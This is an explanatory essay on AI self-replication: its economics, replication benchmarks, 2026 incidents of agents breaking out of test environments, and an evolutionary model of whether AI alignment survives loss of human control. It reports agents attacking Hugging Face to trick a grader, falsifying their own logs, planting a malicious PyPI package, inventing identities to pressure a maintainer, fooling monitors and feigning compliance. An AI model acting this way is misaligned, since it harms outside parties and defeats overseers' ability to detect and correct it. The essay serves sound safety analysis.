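An AI system that multiplies without human permission has to copy its model's files, obtain compute for each copy, pay for that compute and survive people's attempts to remove it. Failing at any one of these stops the growth. If the system can't copy its files, people can end it by shutting down the original. A copy without compute can't run, and a cloud company soon cuts off a customer who doesn't pay. Even a system that does all this dies out if people remove its copies faster than it replaces them.

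How much money a copy needs depends on how long it survives. In an invented example, each copy rents a computer for $10,000 a month, and starting another copy costs a further $10,000. Before its removal, an average copy can pay for this many new ones:

(monthly income − monthly rent) × months before removal / cost of starting a copy

This number corresponds to s/d in the permission equation, so the population grows if it is above 1.

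| Monthly income | New copies if removal takes 3 months | New copies if removal takes 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $12,000 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 6 |

An AI copy that earns $9,000 can't cover its rent, however well it avoids detection. If each copy earns $12,000, the population of copies shrinks if people find each one within three months and grows if they take a year.

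An AI could also steal compute, and then it would need no income. But the processors that run capable models are expensive, and their owners tend to notice unauthorized use, so an AI that stole compute would probably be removed sooner than one that paid for it.

### How far models have got in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests leading models, has a benchmark called RepliBench with 20 evaluations of skills an AI would need in order to replicate by itself, such as passing financial services' identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider. AISI usually gives each model ten attempts at a task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

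The five models that scored highest in the third quarter of 2025 did best at simplified versions of obtaining compute and money. They struggled to install a copy on a new computer and keep access to it. Even the easier steps were unreliable under realistic conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) concluded that models could not dependably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

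Copying a model's files can be very hard or trivial, depending on who holds them. Instances of a private model run on the developer's servers and normally can't read the weights, so an agent would have to steal them. Anyone can download an open-weight model. Researchers have had models copy themselves in controlled settings, such as *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark on which eight models completed 26 of 40 model-task combinations.

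The best evidence on whether AI systems can survive attempts to remove them comes from inside the AI companies. In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to see whether the models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

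Agents inside a developer avoid two of the four obstacles, because they already have compute and don't pay for it. But the developer can search its own systems and read most of what the agents write while they reason. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the scheme almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes.

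An AI with a 60% success rate at each stage could still spread, because software can try again after a failure. If a model had to pass four stages, with an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. But an instance that kept trying would make more than one successful copy on average unless at least 15% of its failures led to its removal.

The true chances could be much lower, because the RepliBench tasks are simplified. AISI warns that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the real world or that it would try to. The chances could also be higher, because the scores are more than a year old and models can deliberately do badly on a test when researchers tell them to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model that planned to do badly without being told to, but the search would have missed a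 model that didn't write down its reasons.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considered long-term autonomous operation infeasible because agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't adapt to obstacles. That is now a weaker reason for confidence, because Anthropic has since described Claude models that worked for 10 to 34 hours on a single exercise and found several ways around obstacles, some of which involved other people's computers.

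### The break-ins of 2026

In early July OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They gained access to its machines and stole credentials for its cloud services, according to CyberScoop, which cites OpenAI's account. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scoring software worked so the agents could trick it into passing them.

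The group grew from more than 50 agents within hours of the first message to about 1,200 five days later. But OpenAI had launched the agents, and they recruited instances that were already running. Their numbers jumped when OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July, and their activity faded on 12 and 13 July as OpenAI's runs ended. This counts as permitted growth in the permission equation.

The group's organisation would have made it harder to remove. A second agent took over from the one that had set up the message board and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, so shutting down one leader would not have ended the project. Agents also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and people searching for a hidden AI population would depend on such records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

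Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which lone instances of Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. To pay for one, it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment services, but it never succeeded. It then found a free email service, opened an account at PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package that 15 systems installed.

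This is the closest thing to a field test of whether an AI can pay its own expenses. The model failed to make what was probably a small payment, but a free alternative existed, so the failure only delayed it. A copy of Mythos 5 would not have a free alternative, because nobody gives away the processors it would need.

AISI saw similar behaviour in late July, when it ran a cyber exercise 122 times with the internet deliberately left open and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent running on Mythos 5 that invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The agent also left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and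 used. Resources can therefore pass from one instance to another without files being copied, although here AISI started the later instances.

None of these systems went on to sustain or multiply itself, and none is known to have copied its own weights, paid for compute or kept running after its operators ended the test. However, METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents did not cover a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as its four. In those four, it found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide anything.

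The agents seem to have broken rules to finish tasks, and more copies would not have helped Claude find the data it was looking for. When METR wrote its *Progress Report*, before the July incidents, it knew of no agent that had taken drastic steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. That is reassuring about these tasks, but an agent told to make as much money as possible would have an obvious use for extra copies.

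The incidents are less reassuring about how quickly people notice misbehaviour. AISI ended every run within an hour of its security alert, but by then the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. OpenAI staff saw models reach the open internet from a closed test environment in late May, and an alert in June didn't stop the tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic disclosed three of its incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found the fourth in August, about seven months after it happened. In the rental example, a copy that goes unnoticed for seven months needs a surplus of only about $1,430 a month to replace itself.

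Slow detection also makes a clean record less informative. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In January, an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test. METR's observation about public use was still correct, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the break-in when they made their assessments.

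### Money and accounts that people give to agents

An agent avoids most of the obstacles if a person gives it a budget. That person passes the identity checks and opens the accounts, and nobody is trying to remove the agent. If it runs on a private model, it can buy more instances from the developer without needing the weights.

AISI classified more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services, according to how much each tool lets an agent do by itself. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions, such as trades and cryptocurrency transfers, rather than only read data. AISI counted published tools, so its data doesn't show how much money agents moved.

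Some agents have received money directly. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey ran on the social network X. Other people then sent it cryptocurrency they had created based on its posts, and within months its holdings were worth more than a million dollars. Ayrey kept control of the account, so the chatbot could not have spent the money on copies of itself without him.

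Suppose an owner tells an agent to spend its profits on more agents like itself. With the $12,000 income and $10,000 costs from the earlier example, the number of agents grows by 20% a month. One agent becomes about 80 in two years, from a single human decision. The owner has permitted this growth and can end it by closing the account. But an owner who lives on the income has a reason to leave it open, and outsiders may have no legal grounds to interfere. This case is a problem for premise 4, because people could stop the growth but might not.

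Premise 5 is at risk if no owner remains. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American company law might let somebody set up a firm, put software in charge of it and then withdraw, leaving the firm with no human members. Other legal scholars doubt that courts would accept this. Even without a new legal arrangement, an agent with a prepaid account can keep running after its owner dies, until the money runs out. If the agent earns more than it spends, stopping it requires somebody else to notice the account and have the authority to close it.

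Lawful income also doesn't ensure lawful conduct. Anthropic reports that in a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. A supervised agent that behaved this way would expose its owner to fines, so owners have a reason to watch their agents, but nobody has that reason to watch an agent without an owner.

### What holds unsanctioned growth back

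Escaped AI can spread only through compute that already exists. It can't build a chip factory, and the people who run chip factories and power stations can refuse to supply it once they know about it. In the competition equations, this limits AI's carrying capacity, so even a population with s greater than d would stop growing once it had taken all the compute it could reach.

That ceiling might still be high. By Li and Bye's figures, a thousandth of the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run between 33,000 and 171,000 agents using the most capable models. That many agents would be a serious security problem, but far too few to take over the resources that people live on.

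Cutting off new chips would also shrink such a population slowly. If it lost a tenth of its chips every year to breakdowns or seizure by defenders and replaced none, it would halve about every six and a half years. It might replace some, since an AI with money could perhaps hire intermediaries like those who smuggle chips to China.

Competition from supervised AI reduces what an escaped copy can earn. A copy that sells ordinary work, such as programming, has to match the prices of agents that run legally on the same kind of chips. If competition pushes the price of that work down to the cost of compute, the copy earns no surplus and stops growing. It also has costs that its rivals don't, because it has to hide and can't sign contracts in its own name.

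Criminal income is an exception, since legal agents don't compete for it. The research company Chainalysis estimated that victims paid ransomware gangs about $1.1 billion in 2023. An AI population that captured all of that income could rent about 9,000 computers at $10,000 a month each. Such a population would be a large criminal organisation, but its income would be tiny compared with the AI industry's annual capital spending.

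Defenders have decades of practice with hostile software. In November 1988, a worm written by the student Robert Morris disabled thousands of computers, a noticeable fraction of the internet at that time. System administrators had it mostly under control within days. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from late 2008. Security companies worked together to block the web addresses it used to receive instructions, so its creators could do little with it, but hundreds of thousands of machines were still infected years later. Police in several countries dismantled the Emotet network in January 2021, but its operators had rebuilt it by November.

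AI should be easier to contain than these programs in one respect. A worm can be smaller than a photograph and run on an ordinary office computer, while a leading model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and needs specialised processors. Copying 700 gigabytes at a gigabit per second takes more than an hour and a half, and security teams look for large transfers. AISI discovered its own incident because its software flagged unusual data leaving a test machine.

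Developers can also monitor every instance of a private model. Anthropic's tests indicate that its new live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in the three incidents it disclosed in July. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use Claude for crime, influence campaigns and other malicious purposes between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which the company disrupted. It includes only cases Anthropic found, so it can't be used to estimate what share of misuse the company catches.

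In online debates about rogue AI, some people think that AIs of roughly human ability could survive even a coordinated worldwide effort to remove them. The AIs might split into hundreds of separate cells, as insurgents and hacker networks do, so that finding one would not lead to the rest. One defender of this view adds that such AIs would have increasing trouble getting chips as people guarded the supply more closely, and that survival alone would not let them take over. Conficker's history fits that picture, since people stopped it from growing but could not eradicate it.

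### Why those limits might weaken

The abilities that models lacked in 2025 are improving quickly. In AISI's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has become faster. Even before the July incidents, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The OpenAI agents left tens of thousands of messages where people could read them, and later agents may be more discreet.

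ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI is responding by isolating its test environments, restricting internet access, controlling access to weights and spending more compute on reading its models' reasoning. Anthropic's newer models behaved better in a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But 30% is high for a company that runs many thousands of instances, and Anthropic is unsure how well the result carries over to the real world, since the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

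Supervised AI may also be a less dependable guard than it seems. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI that reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's arguments that nothing real was at stake. At AISI, a sceptical human stopped the worst attack, and the institute thinks the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Many software projects are handing code review to AI. The agent in AISI's test had anticipated this and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them.

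Open weights could remove several limits at once. AISI reports that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best private ones in 2025. If the gap has stayed the same, open models will match the agents of July 2026 between November 2026 and March 2027. An agent running on an open model doesn't have to steal any files. Users can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and no developer can monitor its copies. An agent that normally rents a private model could also keep an open one in reserve in case the provider closed its account.

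Such a model would not have to escape, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people might deliberately direct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think AI should be free of it. Such a person could pass the identity checks, pay the first month's rent and tell the agent to keep itself running.

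## Whether AI keeps serving people after they lose control of its copying

An AI population that people could not stop might still treat people well if it needed them. Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, that machines would replace people as the dominant form of life. But he thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would depend on people as people depend on farm animals. The machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

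Butler took little comfort from this. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* highlights his conclusion that people should declare "war to the death" on machines and destroy every one of them. He added that if people said they could no longer manage without machines, this would prove their servitude had begun.

In November 2026 Lo and Zhao turned Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model. They ask when natural selection would favour AI that helps people, without assuming that AI cares about people or plans ahead. (The simpler permission equation counts instances but ignores how they behave.)

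### How helping people could help AI spread

In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance in the model is either self-directed or aligned. A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on more copies. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work or maintaining infrastructure, so it leaves fewer copies. A chatbot that charges for useful answers isn't aligned in this sense, because the payments are part of its earnings.

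The aligned share, f, is the probability that an instance takes the aligned action. Copies inherit this probability, so in a lineage with f = 0.2, about a fifth of the instances help people in any cycle.

Alignment can help an AI lineage keep copying itself because instances that share weights, software or data centres can all fail together and may need people to restore them. Ordinary computers can fail together too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. In the model, such a failure affects a whole lineage with probability p in each cycle. Its instances then leave copies only if people restore them or they can recover on their own.

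People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, they help only the instances that helped them. If it is 0.5, they help both kinds equally. With h_H for people's capacity to restore an instance, h_A for AI's own capacity to recover and m for the copies a self-directed instance can normally afford, the average instance leaves this many copies:

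| Action | Cycle with a shared failure | Normal cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | s × h_H + h_A | m × (1 − c) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

Suppose a failure occurs in 2% of cycles, alignment reduces copying by 10%, and AI can't recover from a failure alone, but people restore every aligned instance and no others. A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure, which destroys it. A wholly aligned lineage survives but makes 10% fewer copies in every normal cycle. A lineage in which a fifth of the instances are aligned makes only 2% fewer copies, and people restore that fifth after each failure. In the long run, this mixed lineage grows about 5% faster per cycle than the wholly aligned one.

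When people offer restoration but no other reward, and s is above 0.5, the aligned share that grows fastest in the long run is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

If the result is below 0, the share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1. The first term, p/c, is the value of the insurance, which rises with the frequency of failures and falls with the cost of alignment. The second term accounts for help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, because a lineage has less reason to stay aligned if it can get help without doing so. The third accounts for AI's ability to recover without people.

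For a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of human help, s | AI's recovery capacity as a share of people's | Aligned share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

Alignment therefore disappears once AI becomes about a fifth as good as people at repairing AI.

Butler's conjecture also fails if people help every instance equally, however much AI needs them. A lineage that keeps engineers healthy uses its own resources to do so, while rival lineages benefit just as much from the engineers' work. AI's dependence on people favours kind systems only if people can tell which systems have been kind and help those systems more.

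People could also reward aligned instances in normal times with extra data, chips or money. If the reward is a fraction B of normal earnings, selection favours full alignment once (2s − 1) × B is at least c. With a 10% cost (c) and 90% accuracy (s), a reward of 12.5% is enough. This works even if failures are rare, but only while people have something useful to AI that it can't get elsewhere.

### How the incentive disappears

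A lineage could spend its earnings on becoming self-reliant, for example by buying spare data centres, instead of on helping people. Lo and Zhao compare how much recovery capacity the lineage gains per unit of earnings from each option. Helping people brings (2s − 1) × h_H/c, where s is people's accuracy, h_H is their recovery capacity and c is the cost of alignment. With an accuracy of 95%, a capacity of 1 and an alignment cost of 10%, the gain is 9. Once technology lets a lineage gain more than 9 per unit by investing in itself, selection favours lineages that spend nothing on people.

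The switch is abrupt. If failures strike in 5% of cycles, the best lineage spends about 4.5% of its earnings on insurance both just before and just after the switch, but the benefit shifts from people to the lineage's own backup systems. By late 2026, nobody had reported an AI system that could maintain itself this way, so people still had the advantage.

Growth in AI numbers can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, the help available to each one shrinks as the population grows. Suppose AI's recovery capacity is at first 2% of what people offer each instance. With perfect targeting and the same 2% and 10% as in the table, the best aligned share is 18%. When the AI population has grown tenfold, AI's capacity is 20% of what people offer each instance, and the best aligned share is almost zero. The loss eventually becomes permanent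 if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, failures keep bringing its numbers back down, and alignment may or may not return.

Growth spreads some kinds of help more thinly, but not others. A technician can replace a limited number of processors a day, while one software patch can repair every copy. Lo and Zhao assume the first kind of help here, but the second kind when they study how human and AI numbers affect each other.

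People may also stop checking which AI systems deserve help. Checking takes time and money, and if everybody benefits from aligned AI, people who skip the checks do better than people who make them. In the model, careful people therefore have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. Suppose AI can't recover alone, careful people always judge correctly and everybody else helps at random. With the same 2% and 10%, about 71% of people have to be careful for any alignment to survive. Careful behaviour can sustain itself above a critical level, but only if careful people keep enough of the benefit.

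Lo and Zhao's model attributes the free-riding problem to natural selection among people, which is far too slow to cause it within decades. The problem is more realistic than that mechanism, because companies and governments can copy one another's cost-cutting much faster. A tax-funded public inspectorate could solve it, but the model doesn't include one.

### How much help people need

AI could keep helping people a little and still drive them to extinction. Lo and Zhao write human growth per generation as

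γ + Λ × [f × β₊ − (1 − f) × β₋]

Here γ is how fast people would multiply without AI, β₊ is the benefit to people of aligned AI activity, and β₋ is the harm to them of self-directed AI activity. Λ measures people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If exposure can rise without limit, people need at least β₋/(β₊ + β₋) of AI activity to be aligned in order to survive. This minimum is a third if self-directed activity does half as much harm as aligned activity does good. An AI lineage that grows fastest when 20% of its activity is aligned would then keep helping people while their numbers fell to zero, provided that AI could outgrow people without their help.

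Lo and Zhao prove that AI can't drive the human population to zero if it can't recover from failures without people. When the human population shrinks, fewer people are left to restore AI, so each failure destroys more of it. With less AI, the harm falls and the human population recovers. In one of their simulations, 20% of AI activity is aligned, less than the 32% people need, and the human population declines until the AI population collapses, then recovers. This is the closest the model comes to proving Butler right, and the result doesn't depend on the machines being kind.

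But the proof sets no minimum for the human population. The equations allow a population to fall to a thousandth of a person and then recover, whereas a few hundred real survivors could die out from disease or bad luck. The result also holds only if failures keep happening and AI remains completely unable to recover from them.

In another set of simulations, AI can recover alone, and people's capacity to restore it grows with their numbers. Failures occur in 10% of cycles, alignment carries a 20% penalty, human help is 98% accurate, and people again need an aligned share of 32%. According to the formula, AI reaches that share once people's restoration capacity is nearly six times AI's own. Human numbers grow at first because there is little AI, and this growth makes alignment more valuable. Meanwhile, AI also multiplies, and its self-directed activity does more harm as it becomes more common.

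Lo and Zhao ran this simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point, changing only when the failures happened. People prevailed within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. In one of these runs, five failures in the first human generation held AI back, and the aligned share passed 32% in the fourth generation. In a run that people lost, only one failure occurred in the first generation. AI multiplied too quickly, alignment fell to zero and the human population declined towards extinction.

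The 52% isn't a forecast, because Lo and Zhao chose the starting populations and all the other numbers. Ten human generations last at least 250 years, and some of the other 48% of runs may still have been undecided when they ended. The useful results are that luck in the early years can decide the outcome, and that an AI industry with frequent early breakdowns may be safer for people than a reliable one.

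### Penalties while people still control copying

While people still control copying, they can choose whom to help and also limit the copies left by an instance they judge to be self-directed. With a penalty of 0.3, for example, such an instance loses 30% of its copies.

In Lo and Zhao's example, people misjudge one instance in ten, and AI lineages can stay self-directed, comply, pretend to comply, or copy themselves outside the channels that people control. Before any penalty, complying reduces the number of copies by 10%, pretending by 15%, and escaping by 20%. Pretenders and escapers always avoid the penalty. The numbers below are the copies each kind leaves, relative to a self-directed instance that faces no penalty.

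| Penalty | Self-directed | Complies | Pretends | Escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Only penalties between about 0.12 and 0.56 favour real compliance. A lighter penalty harms a lineage less than complying would. A heavier one makes pretending to comply safer than complying, because people also penalise compliant instances they misjudge.

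Better judgment therefore helps more than harsher punishment. By the same formulas, if people misjudged 5% of instances, no penalty would be too heavy. If they misjudged 20%, the range of penalties that work would shrink to between 0.16 and 0.28, and above 27% no penalty would work.

The example optimistically assumes that pretending is a greater burden than complying, although looking helpful often takes less effort than being helpful. If the burden of pretending were below 10%, no penalty would favour compliance. The example also assumes, pessimistically, that people never catch a pretender. If they caught pretenders as often as they wrongly punished compliant instances, even the heaviest penalty would favour compliance.

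To punish AI, people must also be able to manage without it. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider people who keep skills and equipment that don't depend on AI. These people have 30% fewer offspring in normal times but survive when AI fails. In one example, 40% of people have to stay independent for the penalty to be strong enough. Selection preserves that many only if the chance of a major AI failure is more than 12% per human generation. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people keep the means of controlling it. Governments could pay for backup systems anyway, as many do for emergency food and fuel, but the model doesn't include this.

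### Fast and slow erosion after decoupling

Decoupling is the point at which AI replication stops depending on human decisions. Penalties then end, and lineages spread according to what the new conditions favour. If the penalties had mostly favoured AIs that only pretended to comply, the population was never aligned. Even if they had favoured real compliance, the alignment can erode, and Lo and Zhao give two very different impressions of how fast.

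In the fast example, people keep restoring AI after failures but no longer favour the aligned instances. Fully aligned instances then multiply 5% less than self-directed ones in each normal cycle, with no offsetting advantage. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, of its starting value within one human generation.

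Their Appendix B follows three cases in which the change is much slower. In each, an average of at least 87% of AI activity is still aligned over the first human generation after decoupling, although the long-run shares are only 48%, 38% and 20%. The population takes a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to its long-run share. That is 12 to 45 human generations, or about 300 to 1,100 years at two AI generations a year.

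The difference arises mainly because people in the slow cases still direct their help towards aligned instances. This help partly offsets what aligned lineages sacrifice, so they lose ground slowly. Suppose failures strike in 5% of cycles, aligned instances sacrifice 10% of their growth, and human help is 98% accurate. The fastest-growing lineage is then 48% aligned, and a fully aligned lineage grows only about 1.8% more slowly per cycle. In the fast example, the gap is about 5%. The gap also narrows as a population approaches its long-run share. A lineage that is 60% aligned grows only 0.13% more slowly per cycle than one at 48%, so the last part of the change takes longest.

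The two results also measure different things. The 8% is a ratio of aligned to self-directed AI, not the share of all AI that is still aligned. If there are 99 aligned instances for each self-directed one at decoupling, the fast example leaves about 7.6 for each self-directed one after one human generation, so 88% of the population is still aligned. After two human generations, only 37% is. The populations in Appendix B also start out mostly aligned, because penalties and rewards have shaped them for 40 AI generations.

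Good behaviour in the first decades after decoupling would therefore be weak evidence of lasting safety. In the case that ends at 20%, alignment starts far above the one-third that people need in that example and later falls below it. A slow decline gives people time to improve how they direct their help, but the longer they wait, the rarer the aligned lineages become and the longer those lineages need to recover.

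### How well the assumptions fit AI

Exact copies of a model's weights inherit its behaviour more faithfully than any animal's offspring do. But an instance's behaviour also depends on its instructions and task, and developers currently retrain their models between versions. The assumption that behaviour is heritable therefore fits an AI population whose copying people no longer control better than it fits today's industry.

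The assumption that instances act independently is harder to defend. Copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same situation, and they can coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If all the instances in a lineage always act alike, keeping a fifth of them aligned doesn't protect the lineage, so selection favours either full alignment or none. With a 2% chance of failure, a 10% penalty and perfect human targeting, full alignment survives only if AI's recovery capacity is below about 0.6% of people's, compared with 20% when instances act independently. If AI can't recover alone, human help has to be at least 99.4% accurate, compared with about 86% when instances act independently.

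Nobody has measured the model's main quantities. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that there is no record of a failure like the one they describe, which would eliminate every instance that nobody restored. Such failures may be very rare, since companies keep spare copies of their AI models' weights and software can restart many services after a crash. Spare copies and automatic restarts both weaken the incentive to be aligned.

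Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they chose, assuming that AI could not recover alone. Selection favoured enough alignment for people in 2.4% of them. Making any one of four assumptions more favourable raised this share to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and changing all four raised it to 99.7%. Under the original assumptions, a reward of 20% of normal earnings raised the share from 2.4% to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and do not estimate the chance that people will survive, but they suggest that rewards help a great deal and that no single favourable circumstance is enough.

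The human side of the model is crude too. It assumes that services to people make the human population grow, but birth rates have usually fallen as countries became richer and healthier. AI could therefore serve people very well while the population declined because people had fewer children.

The model also leaves out deliberate redesign, in which AI systems plan their successors instead of relying on selection. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, estimate how much faster this could be. They start with a population whose environment has just changed, leaving only one lineage, a ten-thousandth of the population, that already behaves in the best way. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the resulting loss in growth. This falls to 22 generations if individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, and to about 6 if they also create and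 test a new variant of themselves in each generation.

If redesign sped up the slow cases in Appendix B by the same factor, they would take about 13 to 47 years instead of 300 to 1,100. This is a rough estimate because the two models describe different changes, but it makes the slow cases much less comforting.

Redesign could also preserve alignment, because an AI that wanted to serve people could try to build successors that did the same. But this might not be enough. In Harris's model, the lineages that win the most compute eventually take over, so a lineage that passed on its helpfulness would avoid being replaced only if helpfulness also brought in compute.

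Faster change is not necessarily better for the AI either. In the model from *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, AI systems that judge their variants by a mistaken standard reach the wrong behaviour faster, and testing more variants speeds this up further. Lo and Zhao cite a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding agent, that earned a perfect score by removing the markers researchers used to detect made-up tool use. In the model, selection by real results eventually corrects such mistakes, but very slowly if the mistake is small.

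### Rival models

Lo and Zhao's draft dates from 18 November 2026, so critics have had little time to examine it. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) models the same relationship differently, as a network of people, AI systems and institutions with physical, psychological and social layers. It concludes that mutual benefit strengthens coexistence and governance stabilises it, while unlimited dependence and steps that people can't reverse endanger it. That model addresses whether a cooperative balance would be stable. Lo and Zhao also ask whether selection would preserve the behaviour that such a balance needs.

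*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* treats the relationship as a bargain over resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them no more than it would lose without their cooperation. Suppose people need 30% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. The bargain can secure that share only while AI would lose more than 30% of its output without them. Greater capability weakens this protection only if it also makes AI less dependent on people.

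The bargaining model has no shared failures, so alignment gives an AI no insurance, and only penalties can sustain alignment. Suppose aligned variants give people 10% of their resources and misaligned variants give nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, the expected penalty is 15%. This is more than the 10% that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they become less reliable as misaligned variants spread. Once a third of the population is misaligned, the expected penalty falls to 10%, and beyond that point misaligned variants take over. People would therefore be safer if the monitors came from outside the AI population.

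Harsher penalties always help in the bargaining model but can backfire in Lo and Zhao's. The results differ because the bargaining model leaves out false accusations, which make pretending attractive. Lo and Zhao's model is more realistic here, since every known method of judging AI behaviour is sometimes wrong.

Both models imply that AI's dependence on people protects them only while it lasts. The bargaining paper compares people with American horses and mules, which farmers looked after because they needed the animals' work. The number of these animals fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960 as tractors and cars replaced them.

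A critic could answer that an AI with no need of people would have no reason to harm them. The bargaining paper accepts this if AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have. It doubts that this condition would hold, because an AI with open-ended goals could always use more land, energy and materials, and could take them from people by outbidding them.
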